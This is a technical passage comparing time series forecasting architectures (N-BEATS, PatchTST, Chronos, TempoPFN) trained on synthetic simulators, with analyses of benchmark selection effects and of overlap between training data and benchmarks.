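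To see the argument, let all blocks share the same weights and write $\mu_\ell$ for the sum of the first $\ell$ backcasts. Each block then applies the same function to the context minus this sum, and updates the sum:

$$\mu_\ell=\mu_{\ell-1}+B\,f(x-\mu_{\ell-1}),\qquad \mu_0=0 .$$

The weights in $B$ and $f$ are the same for every series, but $\mu_\ell$ depends on the context. It acts like a parameter that an algorithm estimates in several steps, each correcting the previous estimate. The researchers also show that, for small backcasts, shifting the input this way has approximately the same effect as adapting the weights of the block's last layer to the series.

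The mechanism requires a nonlinear $f$. Suppose a linear block takes a single input $x$, and its backcast is $0.5x$ and its forecast is $2x$. Two such blocks predict $2x+2(0.5x)=3x$. Adding more blocks changes the multiplier, but the network still multiplies every series by the same number. With ReLUs, the correction can differ from series to series.

The researchers tested the idea by varying the number of blocks while all blocks shared one set of weights, so extra blocks added no parameters. Compared with a single block, using more blocks reduced the error of N-BEATS trained on M4 from 12.60 to 12.44 on M3 and from 20.40 to 18.82 on Tourism. Accuracy improved up to about 30 blocks and then declined slightly. When each block had its own weights, the errors were 12.40 and 18.91, so nearly all the benefit came from repeating the same computation.

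This agrees with the adaptation argument but does not prove it. Repeating a block also makes the network deeper, and a deeper network can compute more complicated functions whether or not its intermediate results behave like parameter estimates. To help separate the two explanations, someone could generate series with known parameters and check whether $\mu_\ell$ approaches a function of those parameters from block to block.

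### PatchTST: patches and attention

PatchTST is a transformer whose tokens are short segments of the series, called patches. In the version trained on SarSim0, each patch contains 64 values and starts 32 values after the previous one, so 4,096 past values give 127 overlapping patches. The network converts each patch into a vector of 512 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 attention layers.

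An attention layer scores how relevant every patch is to every other patch, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and replaces each vector with a weighted average of information from all the patches. If three patches have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Feed-forward layers then process each vector separately. After the last layer, the network outputs all 512 future steps at once.

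Patches save a lot of computation, since 127 tokens form about 16,000 pairs, while 4,096 separate values would form 16.8 million. The same weights process every patch, so the network can recognise a pattern it learned from one patch in any other, as long as the pattern falls in the same place within the patch.

Cycles often fall at different positions in successive patches. With a new patch every 32 values, a daily cycle in hourly data returns to the same position only after 96 values, or three patches. A weekly cycle in daily data takes 224 values, or seven patches. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* warns that such mismatches can distort the apparent period of a series, so the network has to learn to compensate for them.

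### Chronos: a language model's backbone

The original Chronos uses T5, a transformer built for language. Its encoder reads the context and its decoder produces the output. Chronos first rescales the series and rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels, which it treats like words in a vocabulary. T5 predicts a probability for each possible next level, and Chronos draws one level according to these probabilities. The two steps repeat until the end of the horizon.

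Rounding values to tokens discards the order of the levels. If the levels are 0.1 apart, 1.04 becomes the token for 1.0 and 1.06 becomes the token for 1.1, but nothing in the architecture marks these tokens as neighbours, so the network has to learn that from data. Chronos-Bolt, a later model with the same backbone, takes the values in as numbers and predicts quantiles directly.

The two output methods behave differently when the future has two possible outcomes. Suppose the next value is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Chronos can put half its probability on each. A network trained on squared error predicts 0, which never occurs. One trained on quantile loss can place its low quantiles at −1 and its high quantiles at 1, but any median between them gives the same loss. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* attributes many models' tendency to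 flatten their forecasts towards the middle to regression losses like these. This flattening is usually harmless on business data but damaging on chaotic systems that jump between two regions.

The Chronos trained on SarSim0 probably keeps only the original's T5 backbone and doesn't round values to tokens. Oreshkin and colleagues say their networks predict all 512 steps in one pass and are trained with a quantile loss. Chronos-Bolt works the same way, except that here each value forms its own patch. The running times are consistent with this, since their Chronos took 52 minutes on the benchmarks and the original Chronos-Small took 702. Its scores are therefore evidence about T5, but little evidence about rounding values to tokens.

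### TempoPFN: a linear recurrent network

A recurrent network reads the series one step at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read, called the state. In TempoPFN, the state $H_i$ is a matrix that the network updates by

$$H_i=A(x_i)\,H_{i-1}+C(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the input at step $i$. The factor $A$ decides what the network keeps from the old state, and $C$ adds new information. Both depend on the input, but the new state is a linear function of the old one.

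Training is fast because the updates are linear. With single numbers in place of matrices, two successive updates combine into $h_2=a_2a_1h_0+(a_2c_1+c_2)$, which has the same form as one update. A computer can therefore combine the updates within many stretches of a series at the same time, then combine the results. Recurrent networks that apply a nonlinear function to the state at each step, like the one in TiRex, have to process the steps in order.

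TempoPFN builds $A$ as a product of factors $I-\beta kk^{\top}$, where $k$ is a unit vector. Each factor affects only the component of the state along $k$, which it leaves unchanged if $\beta=0$, erases if $\beta=1$, and reverses if $\beta=2$. Two reversals in directions 15° apart rotate the state by 30°, so applying both at every step returns the state to its starting value after 12 steps. The state can therefore encode the position in a 12-step cycle, much as a pair of complex poles produces a cycle in SarSim0.

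This ability hardly affects accuracy. *TempoPFN* reports that allowing sign reversals changed CRPS by at most 0.002, and that using only one factor per step raised CRPS by 2.1%. One possible reason is that the network does not need to count steps, because its input includes calendar features such as the day of the week. Replacing those features with a generic sinusoidal position code raised CRPS by 15.5%.

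TempoPFN reads the future steps as well, with calendar features but no values, and predicts their quantiles in parallel. It also adds the final state of each of its ten layers to the starting state of the next, a technique called state weaving, so information from the end of the sequence can influence how the next layer processes the beginning. Removing state weaving raised CRPS only from 0.533 to 0.537.

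### Training on SarSim0

Oreshkin and colleagues trained N-BEATS and PatchTST as follows:

1. Generate a series of 6,000 values and cut out a random stretch of 4,608.
2. Use the first 4,096 values as the context and the last 512 as the future.
3. Replace a random number of the oldest values, between 0 and 4,088, with zeros.
4. Predict nine or some other fixed set of quantiles for all 512 steps, and adjust the weights to reduce the quantile loss.

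The zeros in step 3 prepare the networks for short series, which are also padded with zeros on the left at test time. Because the number of zeros is drawn uniformly, only about 2% of training examples have fewer than 100 past values, while M4's yearly series have 37 on average. That is still more than 20 million of the billion examples. For horizons beyond 512 steps, the researchers halve the sampling rate of the context, forecast at the lower rate, and interpolate the result.

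The settings differ between backbones:

| | N-BEATS | PatchTST | Chronos (T5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past values in the input | 4,096 | 4,096 | 512 |
| Training steps | 250,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Series per step | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Series in total | 1.02 billion | 2.05 billion | 0.51 billion |
| Hardware | 8 V100 GPUs | 8 A100 GPUs | not stated |
| Time | about 16 hours | about 48 hours | not stated |

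TAFSUT's experiments suggest that the mix of context lengths used in training affects accuracy. Si Salem and colleagues found that moderately favoring longer contexts, instead of sampling equally from four ranges of context length, lowered errors on their samples of both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, even when the test contexts were short. A stronger preference raised errors on the GIFT-Eval sample.

### The grid of backbones and simulators

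Oreshkin and colleagues trained each of the three backbones on SarSim0, KernelSynth and ForecastPFN's generator. They also trained a single N-BEATS block on SarSim0. The table gives MASE relative to Seasonal Naive on GIFT-Eval, with CRPS in brackets.

| | SarSim0 | KernelSynth | ForecastPFN's generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.837 (0.573) | 0.977 (0.702) | 1.346 (1.060) |
| N-BEATS | 0.849 (0.602) | 0.978 (0.686) | 1.354 (1.070) |
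| Chronos (T5) | 0.878 (0.608) | 0.987 (0.688) | 1.575 (1.283) |
| Single N-BEATS block | 0.907 (0.643) | | |

Changing the simulator affects MASE much more than changing the backbone does. Among the three full networks trained on SarSim0, the highest MASE is 5% above the lowest. Training on KernelSynth instead of SarSim0 raises MASE by 12% to 17%, and training on ForecastPFN's generator instead raises it by 59% to 79%. Even the single block trained on SarSim0 has a lower error than any network trained on KernelSynth.

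The ranking of simulators is less stable than this table suggests. On the M-Series, SarSim0 is still best for every backbone, but ForecastPFN's generator overtakes KernelSynth for all three, though only by a hair for Chronos:

| M-Series MASE | SarSim0 | KernelSynth | ForecastPFN's generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.877 | 1.051 | 0.949 |
| N-BEATS | 0.869 | 1.033 | 0.979 |
| Chronos (T5) | 0.896 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
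| Single N-BEATS block | 0.982 | | |

This is understandable, since ForecastPFN's generator simulates the trends and yearly cycles of business and economic series but not the daily cycles in many GIFT-Eval series.

N-BEATS also overtakes PatchTST on the M-Series, and GIFT-Eval's results by sampling frequency show the same division:

| GIFT-Eval MASE, trained on SarSim0 | Yearly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly | 5 minutes |
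|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.944 | 0.746 | 0.807 | 0.746 | 0.818 | 0.757 |
| PatchTST | 0.989 | 0.800 | 0.837 | 0.737 | 0.791 | 0.744 |
| Single N-BEATS block | 1.312 | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.763 | 0.868 | 0.800 |

N-BEATS is more accurate than PatchTST on weekly and less frequent data, but less accurate on daily and more frequent data. Patch length may be one reason. A yearly series of 37 values fits into the last patch of 64, which leaves attention almost nothing to compare, whereas a long hourly series fills all 127 patches. The single-block network does worst relative to the ten-block network on yearly data, where its error is 39% higher and also exceeds Seasonal Naive's.

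### Unequal conditions in the grid

Training settings may account for some of the differences between backbones. PatchTST trained for twice as many steps as N-BEATS, but this does not explain its lead on GIFT-Eval, because its MASE was already 0.838 after 250,000 steps. The extra training did lower PatchTST's MASE on the M-Series, from 0.922 to 0.877.

Chronos was at a larger disadvantage, since it received an eighth as many past values as the other networks and trained on a quarter as many series as PatchTST. The shorter context alone could account for its 5% deficit, because cutting the context to 512 values worsened three of the four models in Sikder and Pillutla's test by more than 5%. The KernelSynth column supports this explanation. KernelSynth's short series limited every backbone to 512 past values before a full horizon, and the three MASE values in that column are within about 1%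 of each other.

Among the simulators, only SarSim0 and ForecastPFN's generator competed on equal terms, so the KernelSynth column partly reflects that generator's slowness.

The grid has one result per cell, but a sensitivity test gives some idea of the variation between runs. Oreshkin and colleagues retrained N-BEATS with ten slightly different simulator settings and obtained GIFT-Eval MASE values between 0.844 and 0.852. PatchTST's 0.837 is below that range, so its small lead is probably real.

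It is also hard to conclude in general that data matter more than architecture, because the size of each effect depends on which alternatives the researchers included. All three backbones were established designs, while one of the simulators lacked patterns common in the benchmark. Other choices can change the relative size of the two effects. In Nagpal and colleagues' experiments, one network's CRPS was 1.23 times the other's after training on the same equal mixture, and 2.4 times the other's after training on exponential smoothing series. Larger networks and more data may make the choice of backbone less important, but no experiment has tested this by varying scale and architecture together on a fixed simulator.

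### Swapping TempoPFN's backbone

*TempoPFN* provides a better-controlled comparison. It trained its recurrent network and a transformer, chronos-2-small, from scratch for 500,000 steps on the same simulated series, with the same context sampling, augmentations, optimiser and loss. The GIFT-Eval scores are relative to Seasonal Naive.

| | CRPS, all | MASE, all | MASE, short horizons | MASE, medium | MASE, long |
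|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 40 million parameters | 0.577 | 0.842 | 0.763 | 0.900 | 1.019 |
| Transformer, 28 million parameters | 0.581 | 0.849 | 0.784 | 0.913 | 1.001 |

The overall difference in CRPS is 0.7%, which is effectively a tie because it is smaller than the variation Nagpal and colleagues found between repeated runs of their own networks. Removing a single generator from the same mixture changed CRPS more, by up to 26%. The choice of training series clearly mattered more than the choice between these two backbones.

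Some design decisions outside the simulator do matter, even though the choice between recurrence and attention makes no measurable difference. How a network receives information about time can matter as much as most of the generators behind its training data. The 15.5% increase from replacing the calendar features is larger than the effect of removing any generator except the one based on stochastic differential equations.

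### Patch length

Si Salem and colleagues tested different patch lengths on TAFSUT's backbone. The backbone resembles PatchTST, but its patches don't overlap, and it passes blank patches for the future through the attention layers together with the context. The table shows how errors changed relative to those with patches of 32 values. SQL is scaled quantile loss, and the simulated series come from a separate validation set.

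| Patch length | fev-bench sample, SQL | fev-bench sample, MASE | GIFT-Eval sample, SQL | GIFT-Eval sample, MASE | Simulated series, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −1.4% | −0.9% | −1.7% | −1.4% | −6.1% |
| 64 | +5.7% | +2.4% | +4.0% | +2.7% | +9.9% |

Shorter patches helped on every measure, although the 5.7% increase in error with longer patches is uncertain because that error varied widely between the five averaged checkpoints. Halving the patch length from 32 to 16 raises the number of tokens from 37 to 73 and the number of token pairs in each attention layer almost fourfold.

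Shorter patches improved forecasts about four times as much on simulated series as on real ones. They evidently let the network learn fine detail in the simulations, only some of which was useful for real data. Selecting an architecture by its error on simulated series would give the right patch length here, but would greatly overstate the benefit on real ones.

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* offers an explanation for the effect of patch length. With long patches, the network's first layer represents slow and fast patterns in nearly separate directions. During training, attention aligns mainly with the slow ones, which usually carry most of the structure in a series. In a test with one slow and one fast wave, Chronos-Bolt captured the fast wave with patches of one value but largely missed it with patches of 16 values.

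The best patch length therefore depends on the data. Favouring slow patterns helps when the fast ones are mostly noise but hurts when they are predictable, as in some chaotic systems. Even if a simulator supplies predictable fast patterns, a network with long patches may learn them poorly. The PatchTST trained on SarSim0 uses patches of 64 values, the length that did worst in TAFSUT's test, although its patches overlap, so they start as often as TAFSUT's patches of 32. Shorter patches might improve its accuracy.

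## Testing without tuning on the test data

Shorter patches might improve the PatchTST trained on SarSim0. But if someone trained it with five patch lengths and published the version with the lowest GIFT-Eval error, the published score would partly reflect that selection, even though no GIFT-Eval series was used in training.

Each such decision carries little information about the benchmark. Picking one of eleven variants passes on at most $\log_2 11\approx3.5$ bits, far too few to store a series. But a forecaster results from many decisions, and some of them have large effects.

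### Choices that test scores can influence

| Choice | How test scores could influence it | Covered by a claim of "no tuning"? |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | training further on the benchmark's series | yes |
| Settings for a single test dataset | picking a separate context length for each dataset | yes |
| Simulator settings | adding seasonal periods on which forecasts failed | no |
| Mixture weights | raising the share of generators that lower the error | no |
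| Architecture | keeping the best patch length | no |
| Checkpoint | stopping training where the test error is lowest | no |
| Context length for all datasets | trying 8,000 and 32,000 past values | rarely |
| Resampling for long horizons | trying several resampling rates and filters | rarely |
| Ensembling | choosing which forecasts to average | rarely |
| Leaderboard submissions | entering several versions and citing the best | no |

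Oreshkin and colleagues say that they apply their trained networks without tuning parameters or hyperparameters on the test datasets. Read as a description of what happens after training, this covers the first two rows. Their formal definition of zero-shot forecasting is stricter, since it allows a model trained only on synthetic data to be selected only on simulated series.

A global setting such as context length can affect benchmark scores. Si Salem and colleagues trained TAFSUT in stages with increasingly long contexts and scored a checkpoint from each stage on samples of both benchmarks. Between the stage with an 8,000-step context and the last stage, which they tested with 32,000 past values, MASE fell by 2.8% on the GIFT-Eval sample but only 0.5% on the fev-bench sample. The model also received more training between these checkpoints, so the longer context may not account for the whole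 gain. Still, a designer who looked only at GIFT-Eval would value the extension far more than one who looked only at fev-bench.

Halving the sampling rate lets the SarSim0 networks forecast 1,024 steps ahead, just enough to cover GIFT-Eval's longest horizon of 900. Choosing this factor requires knowing the benchmark's horizons but not its scores. However, someone could still use test error to tune the resampling filter's width and cut-off.

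Submitting several versions has a similar effect, even if each is tested honestly. Si Salem and colleagues rank models with public weights by each release's best variant, chosen separately for each error measure. A release in four sizes therefore gets four chances, and its MASE and quantile loss may come from different networks.

### SarSim0's settings and sensitivity study

Oreshkin and colleagues justify their main simulator settings without citing benchmark scores. They drew season lengths uniformly from 0 to 52 because seasons typically last 4 steps in quarterly data, 7 in daily, 12 in monthly, 24 in hourly and 52 in weekly. They also used uniform distributions where they had no particular expectation, as with the angle of a pole or the depth of modulation. They limited the integration order to 1 after higher orders had made long series numerically unstable, a failure that a designer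 can see in the simulated series without any test data.

They then retrained N-BEATS ten times, changing one setting each time:

- the maximum number of autoregressive terms, from 10 to 3, 7, 15 or 20
- the maximum radius of the ordinary poles, from 0.9 to 0.8 or 0.95
- the maximum radius of the seasonal poles, from 0.1 to 0.2 or 0.5
- the maximum number of moving-average terms, from 3 to 6, or of seasonal ones, from 2 to 4

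Across the simulator settings tested, MASE ranged from 0.844 to 0.852 on GIFT-Eval, where the default scored 0.849, and from 0.866 to 0.876 on the M-Series, where the default scored 0.869. Oreshkin and colleagues conclude that the simulator's performance does not depend on a narrow choice of settings, and that the settings do not appear to be specific to any one benchmark.

Six of the ten variants in the study have a lower GIFT-Eval MASE than the default, so the default was not chosen for having the best score among them. The best variant would have lowered MASE by only 0.6%. These results are reassuring for the settings the study covers. Scoring the variants on the test benchmarks did no harm by itself, because the researchers kept the default, but anyone who now adopts the best variant from the study would be tuning on GIFT-Eval.

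But none of the study's ten variants changes the most influential settings, which are the range of season lengths, the six pairs of seasons in SARIMA-2, and the noise distributions. Removing SARIMA-2 raises the MASE of N-BEATS by 7.5%, from 0.849 to 0.913, which is about thirteen times the largest change in the sensitivity study. A designer who tuned the settings to the test scores could have gained much more from the seasonal pairs than from the pole radii.

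The pairs match the calendar, but that is weak evidence that they were tuned on the test data. The first pair, 24 and 7, suits the hourly data in 31 of GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations, but it also suits most other hourly records of human activity, which have daily and weekly cycles. Oreshkin and colleagues justify the pairs with published studies of traffic, call centres and electricity load.

The range of season lengths, however, suggests that the simulator was not fitted closely to GIFT-Eval. In 36 of the 97 configurations, the benchmark's season is longer than 52 steps, for example 96 steps for quarter-hourly data and 288 for five-minute data. SarSim0 reaches such lengths only through SARIMA-2, for example with a weekly cycle of 168 hours. Someone fitting the simulator closely to the benchmark would probably have added 96, 144 and 288.

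The noise stage is harder to judge. Adding it improves N-BEATS from 0.856 to 0.849 on GIFT-Eval but worsens it from 0.860 to 0.869 on the M-Series. The final simulator includes the stage, which favors GIFT-Eval. Oreshkin and colleagues justify the stage with research on spare-parts demand, web traffic and rainfall, but the scores don't show whether they would have kept it if GIFT-Eval results had also worsened.

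A direct test would be to replace the six pairs with random pairs of similar length and retrain the model. If accuracy barely changed, it would not matter whether the original pairs happen to match the benchmarks.

### TAFSUT's development sets

Si Salem and colleagues disclose that they used benchmark data during development. They scored their ablations on 32,768 forecast windows from each benchmark, spread as evenly as possible over its tasks. These windows come from the same archives as the final scores and make up 9% of the 371,330 test windows in GIFT-Eval and 14% of the 235,039 in fev-bench.

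Those percentages understate the overlap. An even split gives each GIFT-Eval task about 338 windows in the development set, so any task with fewer is included whole, and these small tasks count as much as large ones in the final score. However, the ablations used at most 1,024 past values and 128 future steps, so a good development score does not translate directly into a good final score.

Si Salem and colleagues scored about 40 trained variants on the two real samples. They also prepared a set of simulated series for validation and say they used it to select the architecture. Gated attention and SwiGLU, a type of feed-forward layer, each raised all four errors on the real samples by 0.1% to 0.7% but lowered errors on the simulated series by 0.8% to 2.5%. The final backbone has both, which supports their account.

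Si Salem and colleagues chose the mix of context lengths with a moderate preference for long contexts, which did best on both real samples, although results on the simulated series favoured a strong preference. They also used MASE on the GIFT-Eval sample to choose the GIFT-Eval checkpoint for the version of TAFSUT that they later adapted to real data.

### Eleven generator presets

The clearest test of synthetic validation compares eleven versions of the generator, labelled P01 to P11. The versions differ in the shares of certain process families, the number of seasonal components, or the frequency of recording errors. Si Salem and colleagues trained the same backbone on each version with the same random seed, and averaged checkpoints as in their other ablations.

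Each trained network then forecast 4,096 series from each of the eleven versions. For each version, Si Salem and colleagues compared the network's error with that of the network trained on that version, then averaged the eleven differences. The table shows this average for six versions, and the change in MASE on the real samples relative to the reference, P02.

| Version | Change to the generator | Simulated series | fev-bench sample | GIFT-Eval sample |
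|---|---|---|---|---|
| P10 | no structural components | −0.65% | +0.6% | +1.2% |
| P01 | more non-seasonal dynamics | −0.34% | +0.2% | +0.6% |
| P11 | exactly one seasonal component | −0.34% | −0.4% | +0.9% |
| P03 | more sparse events | −0.28% | −0.3% | −0.1% |
| P09 | different recording errors | −0.05% | −0.5% | +0.2% |
| P02 | reference | +0.16% | 0 | 0 |

Of the eleven versions, P10 has the lowest average error on simulated series, but on real data it is the worst on the fev-bench sample and the second worst on the GIFT-Eval sample. Across all eleven, the correlation between average error on simulated series and MASE on real data is close to zero for GIFT-Eval and slightly negative for fev-bench.

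This is not surprising, because the validation is circular. A network scores well on simulated series if it has learned to forecast what the simulators produce. In terms of the error formula by Hülskamp and colleagues, simulated validation can detect amortisation error, the network's distance from the ideal forecast under its prior, but not poor coverage, since no real series enters the score. That may be why it worked for choosing the patch length, which affects how well a network learns, but failed for choosing the prior.

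The evidence is limited because Si Salem and colleagues trained each version only once. The reference may have been lucky on GIFT-Eval, where only one of the ten alternatives has a lower MASE. Compared with the average of all eleven versions instead, P10 is about 0.6% worse on both real samples. The version with the best validation score should do better than average, but a second training run might reverse so small a difference.

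### How much better the best of eleven looks

Suppose eleven versions of a generator are equally good, and each measured error differs from the true one by normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3%, about the spread between the last five checkpoints in TAFSUT's runs. The version with the lowest measured error will be the one whose error the noise lowered most. The largest of eleven independent standard normal values is 1.59 on average, so that version will look on average $1.59\times0.3\%\approx0.5\%$ better than it is.

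| Equal versions tried | Apparent advantage with 0.3% noise | With 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 11 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.2% |

SarSim0's sensitivity study fits this calculation. Across its eleven configurations, including the default, GIFT-Eval MASE has a standard deviation of 0.3%, and the best score is 0.5% below the mean. One would expect such results if none of the ten changes had any effect.

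During TAFSUT's development, P01 had the lowest MASE on the GIFT-Eval development windows after 200 epochs, 0.6% below the reference, and Si Salem and colleagues used it for several later ablations. After 400 epochs, its MASE was 0.6% above the reference. The team had changed the scoring rules in the meantime, so chance may not be the only reason for the reversal.

The 0.3% noise estimate is probably too low, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other more than separate runs do. When Nagpal and colleagues repeated training on the same data, CRPS had a standard deviation of roughly 1% to 2%. Their networks were small, so larger ones may vary less. With 1% noise, the best of eleven looks 1.6% better than it is.

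These figures are comparable to the gaps between leading models. The top ten entries that Sikder and Pillutla examined span 11.8%, an average of about 1.3% between neighbours. When both models are given the same 8,000 past values, TAFSUT's MASE is 2.65% lower on GIFT-Eval and 1.53% lower on fev-bench than that of Chronos-2 Synth, another model trained only on synthetic data. A selection effect of 0.5% would explain about a fifth of the GIFT-Eval gap and a third of the fev-bench gap, while one of 1.6% would explain more than half of the GIFT-Eval gap and all of the fev-bench gap. Selection may also have improved the score of Chronos-2 Synth, which would cancel out some of the effect.

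If the versions really do differ, picking the best is still worthwhile. Let the true differences have a standard deviation $\delta$ and the noise $\sigma$, both normal. The winner's expected real advantage is then a fraction

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2}$$

of its apparent one. With both at 0.3%, the best of eleven looks 0.67% better than average, and half of that is real.

A version's advantage on GIFT-Eval can be real in the sense that it survives retraining, or in the sense that it holds on other data. An advantage that came from randomness in training disappears when someone retrains the winner and scores it again. But a version may also suit GIFT-Eval's particular datasets better than it suits other data. That advantage would still appear after every retraining, and only a different benchmark could expose it.

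The gain from picking the best of many near-equal attempts is also limited. Even with 1,000 attempts and 0.3% noise, it is only 1%, so luck cannot explain why MASE is 12% to 17% higher after training on KernelSynth than on SarSim0. Deliberate redesign has no such limit. A designer who finds that a model fails on data with two seasons, adds a suitable generator and retrains may gain as much as SARIMA-2 provides. Much of that gain may carry over to other data, since many real series have two seasons, but the benchmark can no longer measure how much.

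### TempoPFN's principles and ablations

*TempoPFN* justifies its generators by four general properties of real series. It uses Gaussian processes for smooth movement, stochastic differential equations for changing volatility, sawtooth waves for asymmetry in time, and step and spike generators for sudden breaks. This is an argument from principle, like SarSim0's, but *TempoPFN* scores its ablations on GIFT-Eval.

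*TempoPFN* also argues that its prior is not tuned to GIFT-Eval's seasonal patterns, because the model forecasts some of them badly. On quarter-hourly electricity data at long horizons, its CRPS is 1.010, compared with 0.656 for TiRex. This suggests that nobody tuned the prior to improve results on those datasets, but it could still have been tuned on others. The model does especially well on cloud-computing workloads and COVID deaths, which have the bursts and jumps that the spike, anomaly and step generators imitate. Training did use the patterns of gaps in GIFT-Eval, but these carry no information about future values, so their effect on accuracy is probably small.

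For fev-bench, TempoPFN forecasts with an ensemble that varies the context length, using up to 3,072 past values, and flips the sign of the series. The ensemble's median running time is 20.7 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for a single pass. The weights stay frozen, so this is zero-shot forecasting by the usual definition. However, someone could still use scores to choose the ensemble's settings, such as which context lengths to include.

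### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for designers to record and publish how many versions they scored on each benchmark. Readers could then estimate the selection effect from a table like the one above. Si Salem and colleagues come close to this by publishing their ablations, without which readers could not examine their choices. If other designers tried as many versions but reported only the last, their forecaster would wrongly appear less tuned to the test data.

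A stricter approach is to fix the design before scoring anything. The designers would write down the simulator settings, training length, rule for choosing a checkpoint, context length and treatment of long horizons. They could still correct faults that show up in the simulated series, such as SarSim0's unstable integration orders. The drawback is that a bad decision stays in the published result. Training PatchTST took 48 hours on eight GPUs, and few groups would accept a poor score after that without trying again. A second attempt is legitimate if they report both results.

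A separate development benchmark lets designers learn from real data without using the test data. In TAFSUT's screen of eleven versions, P09 does best on the fev-bench sample, where it appears 0.5% better than the reference. On the GIFT-Eval sample, which had no part in that choice, P09 is 0.2% worse than the reference. P03 does best on the GIFT-Eval sample, beating the reference by 0.1%, and also beats it by 0.3% on the fev-bench sample. Across the eleven versions, results on the two real samples correlate moderately (about 0.5), and more strongly than results on either sample correlate with those on the simulated series.

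This remedy uses up scarce real datasets and weakens the claim that a forecaster was developed without real data. Under the strict definition, a synthetic-only model chosen on real development series would be zero-shot only if those series counted as part of its source corpus and shared no data with the test benchmark. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench overlap, so a model chosen on one and tested on the other would not qualify. Based on the task lists in Si Salem and colleagues' paper, at least 22 of fev-bench's 100 tasks use datasets that are also in GIFT-Eval, including electricity transformers, Jena weather and Seattle traffic.

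Testing on several untouched benchmarks exposes designs that suit only one of them, and running a frozen model on another collection takes little compute compared with training it. But benchmarks are hard to keep untouched. Once a group has published ablations on one, the next group starts from designs that already did well there, even if it never looks at a test score before finishing. A private test set would delay this, but someone has to maintain it and limit the number of submissions. Tests on data recorded after the design is final avoid the problem altogether, but require waiting for the data.

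Repeating training with different seeds addresses only the random part of the effect, and ten more runs of N-BEATS on SarSim0 would take about 160 hours on an eight-GPU machine. But to compare two simulators that differ by 1%, a few repeated runs would be more informative than another eleven variants trained once each.

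## Overlap between training data and benchmarks

Training on real data can expose a model to the test series themselves, while choosing a simulator setting by its benchmark score passes on only a little information about them. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) traced the data used by 22 published forecasters. Of the 401 datasets it identified, only 6%, or about 24, were not in any model's training data.

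### Forms of overlap

Suppose a benchmark asks for a city's hourly electricity load in the last week of December. A network could have an unfair advantage for any of these reasons:

- Its training data include the hourly load for that week. A large enough network can store the values and reproduce them when it recognises the context.
- Its training data include the same load as daily totals. The network may then know how much electricity the city used each day, and only has to spread it over 24 hours.
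- Its training data include the hourly load up to the week before, which the benchmark may publish as a training split. The network has seen none of the answers, but it already knows this city's daily shape and holidays, so its score no longer shows how it handles an unfamiliar series.
- Its training data include a neighbouring city's load for the same week. If a cold spell raised demand in both cities, the network may have learned when the rise came. It doesn't need dates for this, as long as the preceding weeks looked similar in both places.

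Melbourne's weather and pedestrian counts may be a real case of correlated series. The training data of Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto include both the pedestrian counts and the city's weather records up to May 2021. The test period for the pedestrian counts, at the end of April 2020, falls within the period covered by the weather records. Meyer and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, since nobody has measured whether the weather data help models forecast the counts.

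A reliable check for overlap has to compare the datasets' values, because even exact copies are hard to find by name. "Elecdemand" is part of "Australian Electricity Demand" with the values divided by 1,000, and most forecasting models rescale their input, which removes this difference. Another electricity dataset has three names in different archives. Different datasets can also share a name. Two archives hold car-ride data under the same name and cite the same source, but one contains Uber rides and the other Lyft rides.

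### How much overlap changes scores

Aksu and colleagues trained Moirai's architecture on a new corpus that excluded their test data, and compared the new model with a published Moirai whose training data overlapped with the test data. Meyer and colleagues reprint some of the results. The table shows mean absolute percentage error as a fraction, first without overlap and then with it, for Seattle road traffic recorded every five minutes and Shenzhen taxi data recorded every fifteen.

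| | Short horizon | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, small model | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.70 |
| Seattle, base model | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.83 → 0.42 | 0.78 → 0.50 |
| Seattle, large model | 0.83 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.33 | 0.81 → 0.46 |
| Shenzhen, small model | 1.11 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 2.30 → 2.12 |
| Shenzhen, base model | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 2.42 → 2.16 |
| Shenzhen, large model | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 2.24 → 2.14 |

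The Seattle results look like memorisation. At the medium horizon, overlap cuts the large model's error by 61% but the small model's by only 3%, and a larger network can memorise more. The Shenzhen results don't fit this explanation, because models of all three sizes do worse with overlap at the medium horizon. The two versions of Moirai were also trained on different corpora, so overlap is not the only difference between them.

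Averaged over all the reprinted results, the advantage from overlap is 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long. These averages are unreliable because they include two further sets of results, for hourly Seattle traffic and a dataset called M_DENSE, in which the same numbers appear twice, shifted by one column. At least one of the two sets must be a copying error.

Meyer and colleagues also found a benchmark whose designers had unknowingly included three datasets on which some of the tested models had trained. On those datasets, the best model with overlapping training data and the best model without it differed in mean squared error by 47% to 184%. On the other datasets, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3% to 14%. The paper describes the larger figures as reductions, but an error cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably show how much higher the errors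 were for the models without overlap. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the datasets may also differ in how well pretrained models suit them.

Two experiments measured the effect of training on correlated series from the test period. In the first, Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast passenger numbers on Madrid's metro in 2024 with a model trained on data from other transport in the city, such as buses and trains. When the training series stopped before the test period, the mean absolute error was 439. When they continued through it, the error fell 43%, to 248, even though the model was trained on no metro data. This is close to a worst case, because nearly every training series was correlated with metro ridership.

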